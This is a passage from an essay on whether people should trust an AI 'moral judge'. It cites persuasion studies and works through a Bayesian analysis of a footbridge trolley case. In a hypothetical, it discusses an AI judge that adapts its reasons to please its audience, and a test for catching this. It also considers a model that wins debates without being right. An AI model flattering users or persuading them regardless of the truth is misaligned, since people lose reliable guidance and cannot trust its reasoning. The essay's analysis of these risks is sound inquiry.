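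This has some support on questions of fact. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others (2024) in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not shrunk significantly two months later. This shows that a model can defend the truth effectively, but to show that truth has an advantage, researchers would also have to find that the same model is worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In the study of expert persuaders, inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did.

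Moral questions are harder, because a false moral view can be entirely consistent. If a slaveholder had given Moore's reply to an abolitionist, cross-examination might not have exposed any contradiction in his beliefs. Questioning also favours simple theories. Someone who decides every case by counting lives will rarely contradict herself. If the truth about killing involves several duties with exceptions, its defender will often have to stop and think, and may look worse under questioning than a confident utilitarian.

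Questioning is better at exposing a judge that adapts its reasons to its audience. Tom could give the judge the same case several times, sometimes saying that he approves of the push and sometimes that he condemns it. If the ruling changed, he would know that the judge's stated reasons had not produced it. The test wouldn't show whether the push was wrong, but Tom could use it to decide when to stop listening to the judge.

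### The best case for the judge

One reason for optimism is that people have already given up moral views that once seemed obvious to them, often after decades of argument. An AI judge could answer each person's doubts for as long as that person wanted to talk. None of the experiments has come close to this. The longest conversations lasted minutes, and Myers and Everett's advisers offered a sentence.

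The judge's present faults also look fixable. The order of considerations made no significant difference when they were presented together, and the user's opinion did not significantly sway Claude. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models as legal decision tools, cites evidence that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. But most of that research involved a single persuader, and a judge has to weigh two competing ones.

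People may also change their beliefs after they change their behavior. People who received free meat substitutes came to view eating less meat more favorably. If a society went along with a ruling and nothing terrible followed, some people might lose their revulsion after living with the result. This could happen with a rule about ventilators or organ donation, but it is hard to see how it could happen with the footbridge case, which hardly anyone will ever encounter.

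### The best case against it

A sceptic can reply that a repellent ruling is evidence against the judge. Suppose Tom has no idea how good the judge is. He thinks it is equally likely to be excellent, which means right 95 per cent of the time, or worthless, which means right half the time. He is still 95 per cent sure that pushing the man was wrong. The probability that the judge would approve of the push is then:

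- if it is excellent: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095
- if it is worthless: 0.5

When the judge approves of pushing, the probability that it is excellent falls from 0.5 to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.5), or about 0.16. Tom's credence that pushing was permissible rises only from 0.05 to 0.12. He has reasoned correctly, and has mostly learned that he shouldn't trust the judge.

Making the judge more intelligent wouldn't necessarily help. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, discuss the orthogonality thesis, which says that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. A judge that wins every debate may just be good at debating, and a sceptic would add that its victories become weaker evidence of who was right as it gets better at winning.

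The optimist's best response is that the judge could earn trust on other questions before it rules on the footbridge case. If Tom had already become 95 per cent sure that the judge was excellent, the same ruling would raise his credence in the verdict to about 0.40. He would still think the woman is probably a murderer, but he would have serious doubts.

These calculations cover only the judge's say-so. An argument that Tom could check for himself might move him further, whatever he thought of the judge. But he has already heard the argument about the switch, so the judge would have to give him a new one.
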